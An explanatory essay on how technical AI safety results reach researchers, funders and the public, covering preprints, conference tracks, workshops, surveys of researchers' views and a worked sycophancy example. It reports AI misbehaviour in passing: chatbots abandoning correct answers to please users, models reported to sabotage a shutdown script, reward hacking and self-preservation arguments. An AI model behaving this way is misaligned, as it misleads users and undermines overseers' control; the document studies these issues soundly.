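# Communicating technical AI safety research through conferences, podcasts and online communities

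## How technical AI safety results reach other people

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. The term excludes policy work, such as drafting laws or company rules. Much of this research concerns alignment, which means giving a system the goals and conduct its developers or users intend.

For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, get a correct answer, and reply that a friend says otherwise. If the chatbot then apologises and agrees with the friend, researchers call this sycophancy. A team that measures how often a model abandons correct answers in several thousand such exchanges has a technical safety result, and so does a team that lowers the rate by changing the model's training. Either result makes a difference only if somebody who builds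 or uses chatbots learns of it.

### The size of the field

Few people work full time on technical AI safety. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the whole field, technical and non-technical, at a few dozen people in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. The 2025 estimate it relies on includes about 600 technical researchers among roughly 1,100 people. The technical figure is an informed guess at the full-time staff of some 70 organisations, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. It is probably low, because it leaves out people at universities and companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

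Counts of papers and authors suggest that people who have published on AI safety only once so far greatly outnumber the few hundred specialists. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 peer-reviewed papers from ten conferences, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition and twelve conferences. They found 9,634 authors between 2020 and 2025 whose relevant papers were all on safety, of whom only 1,233 had written more than one.

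### How machine learning publishes

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publish mainly at annual conferences, while most other scientists use journals. A team with a sycophancy result will usually begin by posting a preprint, a version of the paper shared online before or without peer review. Preprints most often go on the open archive arXiv, where anyone can read them the same week.

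The next route is a conference's main track, which publishes fully peer-reviewed papers in its proceedings. NeurIPS (2026), one of the leading conferences, describes the process in its handbook for authors and reviewers. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. Anonymous reviewers assess it, the authors reply in writing, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, considers the reviews and replies. A preprint that names the authors does not disqualify a paper, but reviewers must not look for it. Aggressive advertising during the review period may break the anonymity rule, though the handbook does not define "aggressive". If a paper is accepted, NeurIPS also publishes its reviews and expects someone to present the work in person.

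NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025 (5,290 of 21,575), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei's *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). *Change the Funnel* also describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of the first's choices, so reviewers do detect some differences between papers. But a single acceptance or rejection is only weak evidence of a paper's quality.

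The large number of papers has also led to limits that affect newcomers. For the 2027 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference, an author with no earlier paper at a major venue may submit only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule, it blocked under 4% of papers, but authors in their first year led three-quarters of those. The rule will probably affect AI safety more than most fields because AI safety takes in new people so quickly.

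A workshop attached to the conference is easier to get into. It covers one subject, its organisers review papers lightly, and many workshops are non-archival, meaning that their papers do not enter the formal record. NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to the main track afterwards. Journals play a smaller part. Some, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, take papers all year, and NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting so that they also reach a conference audience.

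AI companies often publish research without peer review. *Rejoinder* (2026), a statistical paper on reviewing, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek release much of their work as reports because they cannot wait for review. Readers get the results early but must rely on the company to tell them what the report left out.

Of the 2,182 conference papers that Silva confirmed as safety research, 72% concerned interpretability (explaining a model from its internal workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 covered scheming and deception by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or methods for controlling untrustworthy systems, although these topics dominate the field's public case. Silva takes the gap as a sign that safety researchers seldom study the catastrophes they warn about. But such work may instead appear in company reports,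 preprints and forum posts. Silva counted only main-track abstracts, so the figures cannot settle whether this explains the gap.

### Origins outside the university

Much alignment work began on online forums. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later turned to the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. His essays drew many of the readers who gathered from 2009 on the forum LessWrong, the centre of the rationalist community. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was working on the same dangers, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a general readership. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to these two writers, and much of its later direction to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The movement supplied the field with money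 and recruits.

Universities probably offered few opportunities for technical AI safety research in its first decade. Researchers had no systems of the relevant kind to experiment on, and machine-learning reviewers expect a theorem, an experiment or a benchmark score, none of which appears in an essay about what a future machine might do. Online forums accepted such essays at any length, and sympathetic donors did not require a list of publications.

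AI safety research began to move towards the large AI conferences in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It restated concerns about AI safety as five problems that a laboratory could study, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Workshops at the large conferences followed. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) reported in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* that the field still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, and invited talks at a few laboratories. The field has since gained dedicated conferences and a new journal for alignment research.

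Silva, drawing on earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, describes the AI safety community as dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and sources. A result phrased for LessWrong readers can confuse a NeurIPS reviewer, and vice versa.

### Whom a researcher may want to reach

The sycophancy team could address several groups, each with different needs. Other safety researchers know the vocabulary and want enough detail to repeat the measurement. The wider machine-learning profession matters because its members train the systems, but the team cannot assume they will be interested. In 2025, nearly nine in ten papers in Silva's collection had neither safety nor ethics as a main concern.

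AI ethics researchers study the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They share AI safety researchers' concerns about opaque models and weak human oversight, but the two groups mostly write papers separately. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links they measured join two authors from the same group, and that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The divide is partly due to disagreement. Some ethics researchers hold that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from present harms, and Silva, citing Gebru and Torres, traces the safety movement's ideas to eugenics.

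The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a habit of presentation. Silva found some mention of harm to people or social groups in 11.3% of safety abstracts, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The gap is wider because the coding did not count catastrophic risk alone as such a harm, but a sycophancy paper that reported only a benchmark score would still fit the pattern. One that also examined which patients had received bad advice might find readers in both fields.

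Possible recruits are a large group relative to the field. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate that fellowships, selective programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor, will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. That is more than three times the full-time technical staff in the 2025 count. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, and probably only some dozens of people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, so a researcher could in principle write to each of them. The public, which includes journalists and policymakers, is the hardest group to describe. NeurIPS (2026) now asks for a plain-language summary of at most 150 words for each accepted paper, with such readers in mind.

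### From exposure to action

Whichever group the team chooses, communication succeeds when someone finds the result, keeps paying attention to it, understands it, thinks differently because of it and then acts differently. Each step leaves different evidence that it happened.

| Step | In the sycophancy example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An engineer opens a video about the result | View counts, downloads, attendance |
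| Attention | The engineer watches most of it | Watch time, reading time |
| Understanding | The engineer can explain what the team measured | Quizzes, interviews |
| Changed belief | The engineer now thinks the fault is common and curable | Surveys before and after |
| Changed action | The engineer tests for sycophancy before the next release | Career records, later papers, changes to products |

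The number of people who see or hear a result is a poor guide to how many act on it, because some of the audience drops out at every step and the remaining shares multiply. In one invented case, a talk has 200 listeners, of whom 80% pay attention. Half of those understand it, a fifth of those who understand change their minds, and a tenth of those act, which comes to 1.6 people. In another, a video has 100,000 views, and 20% of viewers pay attention. Of those, 20% understand it, 2% of those who understand change their minds, and 1% of those act, which comes to 0.8 people. The video has 500 times the audience but half the effect. If the last share were 5% instead of 1%, the video would lead four people to act, more than the talk, but a view count doesn't show that share. People also don't always take the steps in order. A grantmaker may fund a team on a colleague's recommendation without having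 understood its paper.

People who act after encountering a result might have done so anyway, so records of their actions can overstate its effect. The counterfactual effect of an activity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop and 20 of them work on AI safety a year later. If 12 of the 100 would have done so without the workshop, its counterfactual effect is 8 careers. The organisers can't observe the 12, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar people who applied but could not come.

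80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time roles in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is in effect responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the answer would be about 20. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 count, which was only about 1,100 for the whole field. Growth since then, people the count missed and a broader definition of an AI safety job may each explain part of the mismatch.

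Selection bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from the people it is meant to describe. In the imagined workshop, 20 of the 100 attendees went on to work in the field. The organisers send everyone a questionnaire, and 15 of those 20 reply, along with 10 of the other 80. Because 15 of the 25 replies come from people now in the field, the organisers calculate a rate of 60%, when the true rate is 20%.

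Some surveys are biased because they only sample people already in AI safety. When Coefficient Giving asked several hundred such people what had shaped their path, over 60% said a specific field-building project (an effort to increase the number, skill or connectedness of people in the field) was one of the most important factors. The survey left out people who encountered the same projects and lost interest or took offence. 80,000 Hours concedes that these people are hard to survey. The organisation thinks one bad impression rarely makes somebody give up on AI safety, but it does field-building itself.

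## Finding out what the intended audience knows and doubts

Before writing for machine-learning researchers, the sycophancy team needs to know which ideas those researchers already have and which claims they will probably resist. A few surveys and one large set of interviews help answer both questions.

### What machine-learning researchers know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work in AI how well they knew eight technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship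 where Field did the study. People with strong views on AI risk may have been more or less likely to reply than others, so the percentages could be off in either direction.

One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving themselves, because these help with almost anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Much of the case for catastrophic risk depends on this argument, because it predicts dangerous behaviour without assuming that anyone builds a malicious machine.

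According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard the name. More experts (67%) knew at least a little about the alignment problem.

People can know an idea without knowing its name. About 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data, though many of them probably do this every week. 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. A speaker can often leave out the term and describe a concrete example instead.

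The table gives seven of the nine statements, slightly reworded. The group columns show each group's average rating on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
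| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
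| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The 77% in the first row (78% in Field's abstract) is weak evidence of broad support for safety research, because the statement is easy to agree with. Since 43% also agreed that people overstate the risks, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently want somebody to study a danger and still find most talk about it exaggerated. The safety column should be treated with caution, because every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people supplied the data.

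### Why familiarity and concern go together

Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always switch them off, a view Field calls "AI as controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines concern about catastrophe with the expectation that AIs will have self-preservation drives. Field found the clusters by correlating answers to pairs of statements, which shows which opinions go together, but not whether the respondents form two camps or spread out evenly between them.

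Respondents who leaned towards the tool view knew fewer safety terms. For example, 41% of people with little knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 15% of those who knew the topic. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, explaining the research clearly should reduce that scepticism.

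But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read about the subject. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. Even seven such people could produce much of the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated, which was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Someone in a department where safety is a regular topic may also pick up both the terms and the concern from colleagues.

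Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. The texts were an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. The reading took under five minutes. Only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

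Newcomers may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the speaker, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

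Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called their knowledge expert, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the talk, familiarity had not predicted concern, which seems to contradict Field. However, people who attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly worried already, and such a sample can hide a link that exists among researchers generally. Kestin and Soares took their second measurement as the event ended, when some of the audience may have wanted to please the speaker. A machine-learning seminar would be a much harder test of whether the talk changes people's estimates.

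### The commonest objections

Surveys show which statements people reject but seldom why. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers for their reasons in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes in February and March 2022. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations.

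The invitation was like a typical one for a paid academic survey, with a topic, a fee and a duration. It asked about the benefits and risks of AI and about colleagues' attitudes, without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, which favoured friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the money. At that rate, the 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 invitations.

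In the calls, Gates asked when AI might be able to do any human job, including that of a chief executive, and then made two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was a plain-language version of instrumental convergence, the idea that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates often argued back when interviewees disagreed, so the calls were partly a survey and partly an attempt to persuade.

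In interim results from 86 interviews, 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment (41% in the final results from all 97) and about 76% had heard of AI safety. At some point in the conversation, 55 interviewees agreed with the first of the two arguments, and 55 agreed with the second. But 58 called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 16 people both agreed with it and called it invalid within the hour.

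About 22% thought that AGI would never arrive, most often because they could not see it coming from the progress they knew of. Those who rejected the alignment argument gave several other reasons:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- Humans are badly aligned with one another too, and society copes.
- Testing will catch the faults before release.
- Nobody would give a powerful system such a badly chosen objective.
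- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Interviewees mostly responded to the argument about shutdown by saying that designers would avoid creating such incentives or that people, or other AIs, would supervise the system. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI. Another 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews, may have influenced some of them.

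The objection about testing is probably the hardest for a speaker to answer, because engineers make most other things safe by testing and repairing them. Gates replied that a system with a reason to avoid being shut down might not give its makers a second attempt. Gates answered the point about human disagreement by saying that most people have little power and all of them share a biology, while an AI could have far stranger values. Both replies depend on the system being at least as capable as people. An interviewee who doubts that anyone will build such a system has no reason to accept them, and those who expected no AGI were less likely to find either argument valid.

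Some researchers object to how safety advocates put the question. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in a large survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticises the survey for inviting speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and argues that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. A speaker can avoid the first complaint by describing a specific failure and how it happens, and the second by choosing a failure that already affects users.

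Views also differ by subfield. In Gates's sample, 57% of computer-vision researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 35% in deep learning and 18% in areas such as privacy, robustness and near-term safety. Each group had only 17 to 25 people, and Gates put little trust in these comparisons, but they are still a reason to ask who will attend.

### What the interviews changed

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the calls, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. These figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger. But interviewees could answer only yes or no, and a lasting effect on their beliefs doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45%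 reported a lasting effect, slightly below the overall rate.

Gates had no comparison group either. Several striking new AI models came out in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, so some researchers might have changed their views or work even without the interviews.

Interviewees' stated intentions poorly predicted what they did. None of the 13 who had shown some interest in working on alignment reported a new action. All 12 who did report one had either said no to alignment work or never answered the question. Whether people said during the call that they had changed their minds was a better predictor. Those who said they had were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and of the 19 people in the follow-up who had said they hadn't, none reported a new action.

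### Acceptable claims and strong claims

In late 2022 Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, tested which introductions to AI safety such an audience finds compelling. They gave essays and recorded talks to 28 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences, and asked them to rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

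*More Is Different for AI*, a series of essays by the Berkeley machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. Gates's talk and an essay by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman followed, then pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and by Russell. A talk by Paul Christiano and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, both well known in alignment, did less well, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tended to like those last three. In comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and authors who work in machine learning, and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. In Field's summary, machine-learning researchers prefer technical material that their own colleagues wrote for them.

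Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, objected that Steinhardt's essays may have won because they claim little. People readily agree with modest claims, and agreement was one of the three scores. Steinhardt asks readers to take thought experiments about future systems seriously, which many engineers resist, but he stops well short of arguing that catastrophe is likely. If the field chose its materials by such ratings, it could end up with texts that everyone likes but that have no effect.

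Gates's talk ranked near the top even though its claims were not modest, so modesty alone doesn't explain the ranking. Gates argues that a general AI could probably find ways to kill people, and that developers may get only one chance to align it. Participants may have been polite about the talk because Gates was running the study. They may also have been interested in its account of what other researchers think.

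Field's experiment provides a second test of Kwa's hypothesis. If the hypothesis were right, readers should have found the *Wired* article easiest to accept, because it made no claims about AGI. Instead, they rated Russell's excerpt, which explains the fear of misaligned AI, as the most plausible and convincing of the four. Russell's standing as the author of a leading textbook may have helped. One participant complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another of a dramatic narrative without evidence. These results suggest that readers will tolerate a strong claim from a credible author who gives reasons.

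Kwa's worry about the measure still stands, because neither test showed that a well-liked text changes what people believe or do. Suppose 80 of 100 readers accept a cautious article and 2% of those act on it, while 30 accept a bolder one and 10% of those act. The bolder article then leads three people to act, and the cautious one fewer than two. But if the bolder article also persuades some of the other 70 readers to ignore the author's next paper, its advantage may disappear. Nobody has measured these proportions. A good experiment would test, on researchers, two versions of one text that differ only in how much they claim, and follow the readers for some months.

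An author can state the demonstrated result and the larger worry separately, each with its own evidence, so that a reader who rejects the worry can still use the result. Leaving the worry out may win more agreement, but it hides why the author did the work.

### What has changed since 2022

Alignment is now a more familiar idea. In Gates's interviews, 41% had heard the term. In Field's later survey, 70% of academics knew at least a little about the problem, which is a stricter standard than having heard of it. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough that some of the rise is probably real.

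The objection that AGI is too far away is much less convincing than it was. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems have made new contributions to theoretical physics and have reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Field published in February 2025, so the 42% who thought AGI too distant to worry about were judging much weaker systems.

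Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems before considering work on it, and in 2022 Gates conceded that no current system had shown an incentive to avoid shutdown. Speakers now have such examples. In 2025 the testing group Palisade Research reported that some language models had sabotaged a shutdown script to continue a task. The tests were artificial, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether the models were doing more than completing their assigned task, but machine-learning researchers are used to discussing such questions about experiments.

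Researchers have not necessarily become more worried as AI systems have improved. In the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023 the median answer to a similar question was again 5%, although the average was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also lists a 2024 round, but its results had not appeared as of October 2025.

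Published surveys go out of date quickly, so a team should also ask a few members of its own audience. Five machine-learning researchers from outside the safety field could read a draft abstract, explain in their own words what the team measured, and name the first thing they doubt. This would take each of them perhaps ten minutes. If three of the five misread the same sentence, the team should rewrite it.

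### One result for two audiences

Suppose the sycophancy team has tested a chatbot in 4,000 exchanges where a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. The chatbot abandons the correct answer in 30% of them. The team traces part of the problem to training that rewards answers users approve of, changes the training, and lowers the rate to 10%. But on questions too hard for the user to check, the rate only falls to 24%.

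For a sceptical machine-learning audience, the paper could open like this: "Chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user objects. We measure how often this happens and reduce it from 30% to 10% by changing one part of the training." This opening uses no safety vocabulary and describes a fault that readers can reproduce within a few hours. The next pages should compare the method with simpler fixes, show whether accuracy fell, and report results for the same test on other models.

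The team can also prepare for the objections that Gates heard. If readers will say that normal development solves such problems, the team should test several generations of the same model and report whether the rate has been falling on its own. If they will say that testing catches such faults, the team should check whether standard pre-release tests would have found this one. The team can then state the larger worry in a short paragraph near the end: if people reward answers they cannot check, training may teach models to be agreeable rather than correct, and this could get worse as the questions get harder. The team should call this a conjecture and name a result that would count against it.

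Suppose the team has also run a study in which patients received bad advice. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less than the others. For technical readers, the team might therefore present the benchmark first and use the patient study to show why the benchmark result matters.

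An alignment audience already knows what sycophancy is and accepts that AI could be dangerous. The version for them could begin with the result that raises the hard questions: "Our change to training removed most sycophancy where users could check the answer and little of it where they could not." These readers will see the connection to scalable oversight. They will want to know whether the model still represents the correct answer internally when it defers to the user, and whether the new training removed the sycophancy or only taught the model to show it less often when tested. The team can spend a page on alternative explanations that a conference reviewer might cut. It should explain statistical methods more carefully, since the safety researchers in Field's sample were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning terms than the other respondents.

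Both versions need all the figures. Without the 24%, the first audience would think the problem was nearly solved, and the second would miss the most important finding.

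## Presenting at machine-learning conferences and dedicated workshops

The sycophancy team has drafted two versions of its paper and has to choose where to present them. Large conferences usually offer a main track and dozens of workshops, and some have added a special track on alignment. Safety organisations also run their own meetings. The choice affects how long the team waits, who hears the result, and whether the team gets a formal publication.

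The table lists recent timetables from NeurIPS and AAAI (2025). AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and its winter conference covers all of AI.

| Route | Papers due | Final decision | Presentation | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | December 2026 | Yes |
| AAAI alignment track | 1 August 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 20–27 January 2026 | Yes |
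| NeurIPS workshops | About 29 August 2026 | By 29 September 2026 | 11–13 December 2026 | Often not |

### Main tracks

A main-track paper probably helps its authors' careers most, because the universities and companies that hire machine-learning researchers know how selective these tracks are. It also stays in the proceedings, where other researchers can find and cite it years later. But the team waits 20 weeks for a decision and seven months to present. Somebody then has to travel, which can cost a few thousand dollars if the conference is on another continent.

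Reviewers at machine-learning conferences may know little about alignment. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, about one for each submission. Each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer had to cover several papers, some probably outside their specialty. A paper's opening that avoids safety vocabulary helps with these reviewers as much as with later readers.

Acceptance doesn't guarantee an audience either. The 2025 conference had only 87 talks but 5,290 posters, more than three times the number of people who attended in 2011 (1,452). Most authors now spend one session explaining a poster to whoever stops. The sycophancy team might speak to 30 people that way, but it would hear their objections at once and could ask an engineer what evidence would persuade a company to change its training.

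### Special tracks

AAAI ran a special track on alignment at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The 2026 call covers eight areas, including interpretability, modelling human preferences, governance and superintelligence. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a central problem in making AI safe and aligned with human values, engages with earlier alignment research, offers a new method or perspective, and has a good enough evaluation.

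These criteria favour the version of the sycophancy paper written for alignment readers. An alignment reviewer could see the 24% failure rate on hard questions as the main finding, while a main-track reviewer could see it as a weakness of the method. The track also invites work on how affected communities can help choose an AI system's values, which many ethics researchers study.

Authors must choose a track before they submit, because AAAI does not transfer papers between its main and alignment tracks, and NeurIPS has a similar rule. AAAI rejects some papers early. In the 2026 round, the first rejections came six weeks after the deadline, so those authors could soon submit elsewhere.

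The alignment papers fill one of the 48 issues of the 2026 proceedings. According to the introduction (AAAI, 2026), the main track received nearly 29,000 papers, and about 23,000 were still under review after checks for compliance with the rules. That was almost twice as many as the year before. The introduction has no matching figures for the alignment track, so a team can't use it to judge which track is easier to get into.

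AAAI wants its alignment track to give alignment problems the same standing as research on AI capabilities. But a separate track may also make it easier for sceptics to avoid the subject. For example, a computer-vision researcher who browses the proceedings by topic will see a sycophancy paper from that track only if they open the alignment issue.

Special tracks can be harder to enter than main tracks. In 2025 NeurIPS tried a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new result. The sycophancy team could have written one to argue that rewarding answers people cannot check will teach models to be agreeable. But NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered, or 8%, which is about a third of the main track's rate.

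### Workshops attached to a conference

Workshops suit unfinished work, because researchers can use the feedback to improve a later main-track submission. The wait between submitting and presenting is also shorter. At NeurIPS in 2026, the suggested workshop deadline was 29 August, about 15 weeks before the event. But that deadline fell almost four weeks before main-track decisions came out, so a team that waited for a main-track rejection would have been too late for any workshop that followed the suggestion.

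The number of workshops is growing quickly. NeurIPS had 63 in 2025, in San Diego and Mexico City, and has accepted 102 for 2026, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. ICML had 44 in July 2026, according to its workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. Narrow subjects such as mechanistic interpretability can now support their own workshops. But each workshop competes with many others on the same day, and a team at NeurIPS also has to predict which city its audience will visit.

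A safety group can also propose a workshop, which lets it choose the speakers and the subject. NeurIPS accepted 22% of the 454 valid proposals for 2026, so getting a workshop accepted is about as competitive as getting a main-track paper accepted. Successful organisers were notified on 11 July, seven weeks before the suggested deadline for papers. NeurIPS provides a room, sound equipment, poster boards, five full registrations, live streaming and a recording. Organisers or their sponsors pay for catering and extra equipment, and some raise money to bring in outside speakers.

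Some alignment researchers think workshops are a poor main outlet for their work. They complain that workshops filter papers badly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to show an employer. Journalists and officials who look for peer-reviewed evidence may also disregard a workshop paper. These complaints are weaker when a team treats the workshop as a rehearsal and publishes the finished paper elsewhere.

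### Separate meetings

AI safety researchers held separate meetings before the big conferences included much of their work. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter on research priorities followed, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting at Asilomar in California, where participants drafted 23 principles for the development of AI.

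The institute surveyed the people at Asilomar and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported. The survey shows that a varied group could agree on broad statements. It provides little evidence about whether the meeting changed anyone's mind, because the organisers had chosen the participants, who had helped revise the wording.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does and promotes AI safety research, runs a series of Alignment Workshops, with past events in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego and, in March 2026, London. FAR.AI's page on the *London Alignment Workshop* describes the series as a place for leading machine-learning researchers from universities, companies and governments to debate alignment. Speakers in London came from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the University of Oxford, among others.

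The San Diego Alignment Workshop took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS opened in the same city, so researchers already travelling to the conference could attend at little extra cost. FAR.AI's summary, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), reports over 300 attendees. That is half the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, though many attendees had other main interests. Talks covered evidence of deception and possible sabotage by advanced models, and ways to control these models.

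The London workshop was off the record by default. Journalists could attend, but they could report a conversation only if the participant explicitly agreed, and speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. This rule probably makes it easier for company researchers to discuss problems their employers have not published, but it also limits how far a result can spread. The sycophancy team could use such a meeting to ask people at several AI companies whether they see the same fault, but it would still need a paper or post to inform anyone else.

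The headcount in San Diego measures how many people the meeting reached, but not whether it changed their beliefs. An organiser could test for that by asking participants the same questions some weeks before and some months after the meeting, and comparing their answers with those of similar researchers who did not attend.

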